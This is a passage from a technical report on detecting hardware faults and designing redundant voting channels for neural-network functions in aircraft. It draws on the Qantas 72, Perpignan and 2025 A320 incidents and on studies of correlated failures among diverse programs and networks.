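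Suppose a layer multiplies a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by an input matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Adding the two rows of weights gives (4, 6). Multiplying this row by the inputs gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must equal the column sums of the product. Adding across each row of the inputs gives 11 and 15. Multiplying the weights by these numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of the product.

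Now suppose a particle flips one bit and turns the 43 into 47:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 47 | 50 | 97 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 66 | 72 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of the second row and the first column are both too large by 4, so the error must be where they cross. Subtracting 4 there restores the 43.

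Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. If engineers compute the sums of the weights before flight, checking the columns adds about 3n² operations, or 3/(2n) of the original work. That is 75% for the 2 × 2 example but only 0.6% for 256 × 256 matrices. Locating an error also requires checking the rows, which brings the total for the 256 × 256 case to about 1.4%. The actual increase in running time can be higher because the processor also has to move the extra data.

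Because the column check uses sums stored before flight, it also detects most damage to the weights. If the weight 3 turns into 7, the column sums become 82 and 96 instead of 62 and 72. The check can't detect earlier damage to the inputs, because both sides of the comparison use the damaged inputs. It also doesn't cover the steps between multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

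Designers can require the two sums to match exactly if the network uses only whole numbers. With decimal fractions, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so designers have to allow a tolerance, and the check misses any error smaller than that.

Cryptographers have a more general technique called *verifiable computing*. The computer returns its result with a short mathematical proof that it ran the right program on the given input, and a much simpler device checks the proof. Producing the proof can take thousands of times as much computation as running the program, which is impractical for a network that has to finish within 100 milliseconds.

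### Clipping values to their normal range

Each layer of a network passes numbers called *activations* to the next. Engineers can run the network on many images, record the largest activation in each layer and use it as that layer's limit in flight. If the limit is 12, the computer replaces any larger value with 12.

This works because of how computers store fractions. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 for the digits. A flip in the digits usually matters little, while a flip in the exponent can change the number enormously. Engineers study such effects by *fault injection*, in which they flip bits on purpose and record what happens with and without a protection. Here is the result for a single activation of 0.75 and limits of 0 and 12:

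| Bit flipped | New value | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | 0 |
| Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 12 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest digit bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest digit bit | 0.75000006 | 0.75000006 |

Only one of the 32 possible flips produces an enormous number. Without clipping, that number would outweigh all the other values in the next layer. The clipped value is still wrong, but the next layer combines it with hundreds of correct values, so the effect on the final position is often small. The other flips produce errors within the normal range, which clipping leaves almost unchanged.

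The same pattern holds for weights, nearly all of which are smaller than 2. At 0.4 bit flips an hour and with no other protection, one weight would become enormous about every 80 hours. Clipping limits the resulting activations, but the damaged weight stays in memory and distorts every image until a CRC or error-correcting memory detects it.

Clipping requires one comparison per activation. It helps less in a network with 8-bit numbers, where a bit flip changes a value by at most 128 steps. It can also distort a correct result when an unusual but valid image produces a larger activation than any the engineers recorded. A wider limit avoids this but lets larger errors through. Clipping reads and changes the network's inner values, so it isn't strictly a black-box safeguard.

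Full fault-injection studies flip thousands of random bits across a whole network and count how many flips change its answer, which gives a rate per injected fault. To get a rate per flight hour, engineers multiply this by the number of upsets they expect in an hour.

### NASA's camera checks on a centreline tracker

Yuning He of NASA and colleagues applied several of these checks to a learned function that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. The team ran all the tests in a flight simulator.

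The monitor's rules use *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give this rule for the heading error, he:

(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H[2 s](he < −10° ∨ he > 10°)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and H[2 s] means "at every moment of the last two seconds". The rule therefore holds if the heading error is within 10 degrees now or was within 10 degrees at any moment in the last two seconds. If the monitor runs ten times a second, one wild value does not raise an alarm, but about 20 in a row do.

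The two seconds are a *persistence time*, the time a violation must last before the system acts on it. This delay prevents false alarms from brief errors that the steering would smooth out. An aircraft taxiing at no more than 5 metres a second covers at most 10 metres in that time. On final approach at 50 metres a second, it would cover 100 metres, so designers can't simply reuse the taxiing values for landing.

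He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list a longer set of rules. These are the ones that concern the camera and the network's output:

| What the monitor checks | Condition for an alarm | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Camera status | Camera not working for an extended time | Dead camera |
| Image brightness | Too dark or too bright | Wrong exposure |
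| Image sharpness | Too blurred | Fogged lens |
| Obstruction | Dirt in a sensitive part of the image for an extended time | Insect on the lens |
| Output range | Distance or heading error implausibly large | Corrupted output |
| Output rate | Either output changes too fast | Output that jumps around |
| Frozen output | Neither output changes for an extended time | Repeated image |

The obstruction check is the most elaborate. To find out where dirt matters, the team placed a black square at different positions in the simulated camera image and had the aircraft taxi down the runway, which took about three minutes per run. The dirt made no difference in many positions, but it was dangerous near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, where the team suspects the network detects the centreline.

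During operation, a conventional algorithm finds the obstructed parts of the image, and the monitor compares them with the map of dangerous areas. It adds up the overlaps, giving more weight to riskier areas, and tests whether the total stays above a limit for long enough. It also checks for other explanations, such as darkness, so that taxiing at night doesn't set off the dirt alarm. This monitor is more complex than one that raises an alarm for every speck of dirt, but it avoids many unnecessary shutdowns of a network that is working well.

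The team also tested a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to it when dirt covers an area that is dangerous for the first network. The map is specific to one network, so engineers would have to repeat the simulations after retraining.

He and Schumann say the monitor needs minimal computing compared with the network. Their work shows how to write such rules, but they don't report how often the monitor catches a fault or raises a false alarm. The tracker was a prototype. In He and colleagues' tests of different starting positions, only about half of the runs stayed within 40 feet of the centreline, even with a clean lens.

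### The A320 event of 30 October 2025

In October 2025, an elevator aileron computer (ELAC) on an A320 airliner malfunctioned, possibly because radiation had corrupted its data. ELACs control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The computer had no neural network or other learned function.

JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' preliminary findings as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. The crew diverted to Tampa. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it,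 and that it probably happened while control was switching from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that technicians replaced ELAC 2.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that it had analysed the event and found that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The suspected vulnerability was in one combination of hardware and software, the ELAC B with software standard L104. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, and that the same hardware with earlier software was not vulnerable.

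EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to return each affected computer to the previous standard, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight, but could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, also allows later approved units. According to the new directive, in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

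Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The change was quick for most of them. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft needed it, at three hours of work each. Aviation Week's *EASA orders immediate Airbus A320 flight control software changes* reports that some aircraft needed their old hardware reinstalled, which took longer.

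The public documents don't identify which data changed or which check should have caught it. The causal link is also unproven. The US investigators call a concern with the software's design a "possible contributing factor", and EASA used the same phrase for the computer's malfunction in July 2026. 24 Kanal goes further and reports as fact that cosmic rays damaged the data.

In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), two specialists call Airbus's reference to "intense" radiation somewhat puzzling, because the aircraft would have met only normal levels for its altitude that day. The large solar storm came almost two weeks later. A solar storm is therefore an unlikely cause, but a particle strike is still possible, since upsets also happen in calm conditions.

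It is also odd that new software could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) could at first think of only one explanation, that the update had removed code that protected the earlier version. Pont wonders whether the larger program left too little memory for duplicate copies, but calls this pure speculation. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its critical data lacked protection such as triple copies. All three explanations are consistent with Airbus removing the risk by reverting to the old software. If any of them is right, engineers should repeat their fault-injection tests after every software update, even when the hardware stays the same.

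### Intact data and a wrong position

A system can pass its integrity checks and still make a wrong decision. NASA's centreline tracker performed well in the late morning but failed in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway ahead. The camera was working and the afternoon images were sharp and undamaged, but the network had trained only on images taken at 9:00. Schumann and He restricted the tracker to the hours between 9:00 and 14:30, which narrows its operational design domain.

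The runway finder's most dangerous error goes undetected in the same way. If the network marks the taxiway beside the runway on a clear day, the image is fresh, its CRC matches, the weights are intact and the matrix sums agree. The activations are normal because no hardware has failed. The estimated position also changes smoothly from one image to the next as the aircraft descends towards the taxiway, so it stays within the range and rate limits.

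## Redundancy and voting: how several channels become one output

A position that drifts smoothly towards the taxiway can pass every integrity check, but it won't match a correct position from another source. To allow this comparison, the aircraft carries two or more redundant *channels*, each a set of equipment that can produce the output by itself, and a voter turns their outputs into one. Some arrangements keep the function running after a fault, while others only detect a disagreement and shut it down.

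### From two channels to four

In a *command/monitor pair*, both channels calculate the output, but only the command channel steers the aircraft. The monitor channel compares the two results and disconnects the command channel if they differ by too much for too long. The comparison doesn't show which channel is wrong, so a fault in the monitor channel also shuts the pair down.

Two equal channels that can each steer do slightly better. If one stops and its watchdog trips, the other can continue alone, but nothing then checks its output. If both keep running but disagree, both have to shut down.

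With three channels, two that agree can outvote the third, and the function continues. The remaining two can detect a second fault but not survive it. Four channels can survive two faults if the voter removes the first faulty channel before the next one fails. The Space Shuttle ran four identical computers this way during launch and re-entry. Designers can also arrange four channels as two command/monitor pairs, so that one pair takes over when the other shuts itself down.

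| Arrangement | One channel stops | One channel gives a wrong output | Two channels give the same wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command/monitor pair | Function lost | Function lost | Wrong output |
| Two equal channels | Function continues, unchecked | Function lost | Wrong output |
| Two command/monitor pairs | Function continues | Function continues | Wrong output if both are in the active pair |
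| Three channels with a vote | Function continues | Function continues | Wrong output |
| Four channels with a vote | Function continues | Function continues | Tie, function lost |

A command/monitor pair may be enough for the runway finder early in the approach, but a few metres above the runway, the finder needs an arrangement that keeps working after a fault. Identical copies of the network would share its learned errors, so running several copies protects mainly against hardware faults.

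### The flight-control computers of the Airbus A330 and Boeing 777

Airbus uses command/monitor pairs. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes the A330's five flight-control computers, three primary and two secondary. Each has a command channel and a monitor channel with separate processors, memories and power supplies. One primary computer, the master, calculates the orders for all the control surfaces, and the computers move the surfaces assigned to them. If the computer that moves the elevators shuts down that function, the next in a fixed order takes over: primary 1, primary 2, secondary 1, secondary 2.

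Airbus also gave the primary and secondary computers different hardware and software, and had separate teams write the software for the command and monitor channels. A coding error by one team should therefore show up as a disagreement between the channels. But both teams worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it would affect both channels.

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers of the same design, according to FlightGlobal. Each contains three *lanes*, which perform identical calculations on different microprocessors with separate power supplies. If a lane fails, only that lane shuts down, and the computer can operate normally on the other two. A common design for three such computers sends each actuator the middle of their three commands.

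Yeh's 2003 patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, describes a smaller version with two lanes per computer. The lanes use different processors and different compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). If a design flaw in one processor produces a wrong result, the lanes' results differ and the computer stops sending commands.

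### Four ways to vote

Suppose three channels, each with its own camera and computer, estimate how far the cargo aircraft is to the right of the runway's centreline. The true distance is 2.0 metres. Channel A gives 1.8 metres, channel B gives 2.6, and channel C, which is faulty, gives 52.

*Exact match* accepts a value only if at least two channels produce exactly that value. No two of these three values match, so the voter has no output even though two channels are healthy. The method works when all the computers receive the same image and do the same arithmetic in the same order, and it then detects even a single wrong bit. It would not suit the A330, whose channels run on unsynchronised clocks and read the sensors at slightly different times.

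*Agreement within a tolerance* allows for small differences. The voter might average every value within 3 metres of the middle one. It then rejects C and produces (1.8 + 2.6)/2 = 2.2 metres. Measuring from the middle value avoids an ambiguity in comparing channels in pairs. If C gave 5.0 metres, in a pairwise comparison it would agree with B (2.4 metres away) but not with A (3.2 metres away).

*Middle-value selection* sorts the values and takes the middle one, here 2.6 metres. If C gave −52 instead, the output would be 1.8. The output stays within the range of the two healthy channels whatever a single faulty one produces. The voter needs no tolerance and doesn't have to identify the faulty channel.

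A *weighted average* uses every value but gives some more influence than others. Fixed weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 produce 12.2 metres, because even a fifth of 52 is a large number. Designers can instead make the weight shrink as a value moves away from the others, for example with

w = 1 / (1 + (d/3)²),

where d is the distance in metres from the middle value. The weights are then about 0.93 for A, 1 for B and 0.004 for C, and the output is 2.3 metres. The output changes gradually as a channel drifts away, whereas a tolerance makes it jump when a channel crosses the limit.

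| Voting rule | Output if C gives 52 m | Output if C gives 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | None |
| Average of values within 3 m of the middle | 2.2 m | 3.1 m |
| Middle value | 2.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Weighted average, fixed weights | 12.2 m | 2.8 m |
| Weighted average, weights that shrink with distance | 2.3 m | 2.9 m |

With the tolerance rule, the small fault does more harm than the large one, because the voter discards the 52-metre value but includes the 5-metre value in the average, which makes the output 1.1 metres too large.

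None of these rules gives a good answer if two channels are wrong in the same way. If A gave 51 metres, the middle value would be 51, and the tolerance rule would reject B, the only healthy channel.

### Tolerance and persistence time

A tight tolerance detects smaller faults but causes more false alarms. Suppose the errors of healthy channels vary randomly from image to image with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The difference between two channels then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that difference exceeds 3 metres in 3.4% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, this happens about 1,200 times an hour even when every channel is healthy.

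A persistence time removes most of these alarms by requiring several violations in a row. If a single violation has probability q and successive images are independent, k violations in a row have probability qᵏ. The table shows the effect for an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second.

| Tolerance | Violations in a row | False alarms per hour | Distance flown before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1,200 | Up to 5 m |
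| 3 m | 5 | 0.0016 | Up to 25 m |
| 3 m | 10 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Up to 50 m |
| 6 m | 1 | 0.8 | Up to 5 m |
| 6 m | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Up to 10 m |

False alarms would be much more common in practice because successive images are not independent. Glare that lasts for 20 images, for example, can cause ten violations in a row. Designers have to measure how long such disturbances last and choose a persistence time longer than that. They also have to accept that an error smaller than the tolerance can continue indefinitely without an alarm.

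On airliners, a disagreement between sensors must last quite a long time before it triggers a warning to the pilots. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* gives the values for the 737, which compares its left and right sensors. One warning appears when the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds, and another when the two angles of attack differ by more than 10 degrees for at least 10 seconds. The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft, and the wing stalls if it becomes too large.

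The voting rule determines how dangerous the delay is. In a command/monitor pair, the suspect output keeps steering the aircraft until the persistence time runs out. A middle-value voter ignores a single bad channel from the first image, so the persistence time only determines when to exclude that channel permanently.

The first plan for the Space Shuttle combined these rules by discarding any input that differed by more than a threshold and selecting the middle value. According to NASA's history of the Shuttle's avionics, the process seemed relatively simple at first but proved "extremely complex and troublesome".

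### The two-out-of-three formula

Suppose each of three channels fails during a flight with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if at least two channels fail. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails while the third channel works with probability p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. The total is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01, this gives 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 2.98 × 10⁻⁴, about 34 times lower than for a single channel. The figure includes both lost and misleading outputs. If two failed channels give different wrong values, the voter may find no majority, and the output is lost. If they give the same wrong value, the voter outputs that value.

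A pair that shuts down on disagreement loses the function if either channel fails. The probability of this is 2p − p², or 0.0199, nearly twice that of a single channel failing. But the pair produces a misleading output only if both channels fail in the same way, which has a probability of at most p², or 10⁻⁴.

In a 1962 analysis, Lyons found that triple redundancy greatly improves a system that is already reliable but does little for an unreliable one, and can even make it worse. This matches the formula, in which the vote fails as often as a single channel at p = 0.5 and more often above that.

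The voter can fail too. If it fails in one flight in a thousand, the total probability of failure per flight rises from about 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³, and the voter becomes the main cause. Designers therefore keep voters simple or give each actuator its own voter.

A *common-mode failure*, in which one cause affects several channels together, violates the assumption of independence. Suppose 5% of a channel's failures come from causes that affect all three. At p = 0.01, these add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, more than independent failures contribute. The imbalance grows as channels become more reliable. At p = 10⁻⁵, independent failures contribute 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and common causes 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the formula alone would understate the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

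The formula also assumes that all three channels work at the start of the flight. If one has already failed, only a pair remains, and the next fault can stop the function. The A330's computers can reject a sensor unit for the rest of a flight without warning the crew. A pilotless aircraft should at least record such a rejection and block the next take-off until a technician has dealt with it.

### When one channel sends different values to different receivers

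So far, every voter has received the same three values, but some faults can cause voters to receive different ones. A weak transmitter may produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. A message may also arrive so close to the deadline that one computer accepts it and another rejects it. Engineers call such faults *Byzantine*, after a 1982 paper that compared the problem to Byzantine generals trying to agree on an attack while some of them are traitors.

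Suppose computers A, B and C vote on whether to land or go around. The case is borderline, so A votes to land and B votes to go around, although both are working correctly. C is faulty and sends "land" to A and "go around" to B. A counts two votes for landing, and B counts two for going around. If A controls the engines and B controls the elevators, the aircraft pulls up without adding power.

Comparing messages doesn't solve the problem. If C sends B "go around" but A reports to B that C voted to land, B can't tell whether C sent two different messages or A is misreporting what it received, because B has the same evidence in both cases.

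A fourth computer, D, resolves this. Each computer passes on what it received from C, and each healthy computer takes the majority of the three versions it holds. If C sends "land" to D, the result is:

| Computer | Received from C | Relayed by the other two | C's vote by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Land | B: go around, D: land | Land |
| B | Go around | A: land, D: land | Land |
| D | Land | A: land, B: go around | Land |

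The computers handle every other vote in the same way. A, B and D end up with the same list of four votes, so they reach the same decision if they also use the same rule for ties. In general, tolerating f faults of this kind requires at least 3f + 1 computers and f + 1 rounds of messages. Three computers can be enough if each signs its messages with a code that the others cannot forge. A can then forward C's signed message to B, which proves to B that C sent two different votes.

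Byzantine faults are less dangerous for measurements than for yes-or-no choices on which the computers must agree, such as whether to go around or which channel to exclude. In the runway example, if C sends −52 metres to A and 52 metres to B, middle-value selection gives 1.8 metres in A and 2.6 in B, and the autopilot can tolerate the 0.8-metre difference.

### Qantas flight 72: one faulty unit gets past the selection logic

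On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped and it lost 690 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the event to false angle-of-attack values from one of three sensor units. The unit was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another, and its built-in tests failed to mark the angle-of-attack data as invalid.

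The A330 used the middle value for most measurements, but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with two protections against a faulty value:

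- If any sensor differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over 1 second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed from the middle value by more than a threshold, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

After those 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average without comparing the sensors or limiting how fast the value could change. A short false value, or spike, could therefore start the holding period without lasting long enough for the computers to reject the unit. If another spike was present exactly when the period ended, it went straight into the calculation. Airbus's simulation of the event reproduced this sequence:

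| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, another spike | 2.3° | About 26° |

At 26 degrees, the wing would have been far above its stall angle, so the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. Middle-value selection would have excluded the spike, because sensors 2 and 3 were both working.

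The redundant computers didn't prevent a repeat. The command and monitor channels of primary computer 1 read the spikes at slightly different times, so they computed different elevator positions, and the computer stopped controlling the elevators. Primary computer 2 took over, but it used the same selection logic and data from the same faulty unit. The nose dropped again less than three minutes after the first time, even though all the computers had followed their specification.

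Airbus had introduced the weakness while fixing a different one. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the logic and added the holding period. In its safety assessment, Airbus considered two units failing at once, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but missed repeated spikes from one unit.

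ATSB considers it likely that a systematic check of every type of input would have found the problem, especially if it had covered the moments when the logic switches modes. This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, so random testing would have had little chance of finding it. ATSB (2011) reports that Airbus has since redesigned the logic so that incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect it.

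### Perpignan: two frozen sensors agree

Seven weeks later, on 27 November 2008, an A320 on an end-of-lease check flight crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze during the cruise and stopped both sensors from moving.

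Albright, who reproduces the French investigators' findings, gives the frozen angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both are normal for cruising flight, and they were close enough to each other that the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning, although the third sensor still worked.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to see the computers' stall protection take effect. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by French investigators, describes this as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. The protection never activated, because the frozen sensors kept indicating a safe angle. At 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, the third sensor triggered a stall warning, and the crew lost control during the recovery.

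Another comparison had detected a problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel used from the take-off weight. The results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it.

Six years later, two frozen sensors had the opposite effect on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao. BFU (2015), the German accident investigation bureau, reports that sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. That angle was safe at first, but the limit at which the computers intervene falls as the aircraft speeds up. When the limit reached 4.2 degrees, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. They also rejected sensor 3, the only one working. The commander stopped the descent by pulling back on the sidestick, and the crew later turned off one of the units with a frozen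 sensor, which disabled the protection.

A check for frozen values might have caught the fault, since the readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half. But it would have needed a long persistence time, because the true angle also changes little in steady flight. The US Department of Transportation has published a directive requiring new software for the A320 family's elevator aileron computers that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

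If a shared cause produces different errors in each channel, comparing the channels can still detect the problem. In another case that the ATSB investigated, blocked drain holes let water distort all three of an aircraft's airspeed measurements at various times during take-off and climb. The system detected the errors and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and the pilots landed safely. On a pilotless aircraft, the same response would leave the aircraft uncontrolled unless a backup function took over.

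## When several AI decision functions disagree

At Perpignan, two sensors agreed on a false angle of attack because water had frozen inside both. Neural networks can agree on a wrong answer even when no component has failed. If a freshly paved taxiway looks more like a runway than the real runway does, three separately trained networks may all identify the taxiway as the runway, and the voter will pass on the error.

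The two-out-of-three formula assumes that failures are *independent*. Two networks that are each wrong on 1% of images would then both be wrong on only one image in 10,000. Designers try to get close to independence through *diversity*, which means building the channels with separate teams, training data, network designs or sensors. The best known of the experiments testing how well this works used ordinary programs.

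### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. The students could not discuss the task with each other. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests on all 27 and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

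Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed just under 1% of the tests. At these rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

Separating the programmers did little to prevent shared failures, since these involved students from both universities. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact mathematics but can change the answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder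 than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. They did not blame the specification for any of these faults.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and the experiment covered a single problem. They wrote that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method objected anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed the work.

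In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

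Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for much of the single-program average, which is about 173 without it. The rest of the data fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the programs fail on the same 419 tests. Three programs picked at random include at least two of those 18 in 31% of cases, and 31% of 419 is about 131. Voting therefore removed almost all errors made by only one of the three programs, but did not help when at least two made the same mistake.

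### Shared errors among neural networks

Neural networks can resemble each other in more ways than programs can, because they can share training images as well as a design. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven networks that detect objects in images from a driving simulator. They counted an error when a network missed an object or reported one that was not there. The table gives the overlap in errors for five of the 21 pairs.

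| Pair of networks | Both wrong | Highest overlap possible if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. YOLOv8n and FCOS were both wrong on 7.8% of objects, and at least one was wrong on 27.1%, so their separate error rates add up to 34.9%. The product of two rates with that sum is largest when they are equal, so it is at most 17.45% squared, or 3.0%.

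The YOLO networks belong to one family and share the most errors. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of *backbone*, the large first part of a network that extracts shapes and textures from the image. Even FCOS and SSD, the pair with the least overlap, were wrong together nearly twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

A second camera helped less than a second network. When Nagao and Machida ran YOLOv8n on images from two cameras 30 centimetres apart, both results were wrong for 15.5% of objects. When they ran two different networks on one image, both were wrong for 9.6%.

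Adding networks did not always improve the vote. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, a majority vote among three networks reached 0.560, while RetinaNet, one of the three, scored 0.588 alone. Adding a fourth network raised the vote's score to 0.609, and adding a weak fifth lowered it to 0.559. All five networks were right on the same object only 62.8% of the time, so an alarm at every disagreement would sound very often.

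These results come from one simulated town and are weak evidence about runways, but the same pattern appears in a very different task. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, a 2026 study of language models that sort texts into categories, found that models with different designs still shared mistakes more than twice as often as expected by chance, and models with similar designs overlapped about twice as much again.

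Different kinds of sensor should fail together less often, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software can delay or corrupt the data before the system combines them, and that a calibration error can shift positions while every sensor appears to work normally. Different sensors can also share a weakness. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety design of a BMW that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, gives the example of radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) both missing a stationary object because their software has difficulty separating it from the background.

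### What a few shared failures do to a vote

Suppose each of three channels fails with probability p = 0.01, and a tenth of those failures are common-mode failures. The shared part has probability 0.001. The remaining 0.009 is independent, so the voting formula applies to it:

3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.00024.

Together, the two parts give about 1.2 × 10⁻³, some four times the 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ that full independence would give.

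| Share of failures common to all channels | Probability that the vote fails | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 34 times |
| 1% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 times |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 8 times |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 times |

If a tenth of a channel's failures are common to all channels, voting can be at most ten times as reliable as a single channel, however many channels the designer adds. Improving each channel does not change this tenfold limit.

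Engineers can express the correlation between channels as a single correction factor, c. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) bounds the failure probability of a three-way vote by 3cp². In the example with a tenth of failures in common, c is about 4.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a different measure, the fraction of the expected gain from voting that a system actually achieves. This can be misleading for safety work, since the example above achieves 90% of the expected gain and still fails four times as often as expected. Real systems can do much worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining different language models achieved less than half of the expected gain. At p = 0.01, the vote would then fail more than 0.5% of the time.

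### The GE runway-alignment study

After touchdown, an aircraft must point its nose along the runway and stay near the centreline. Paul, Prince and colleagues at General Electric's aerospace and research companies designed a hypothetical system for this task in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). The FAA sponsored the study.

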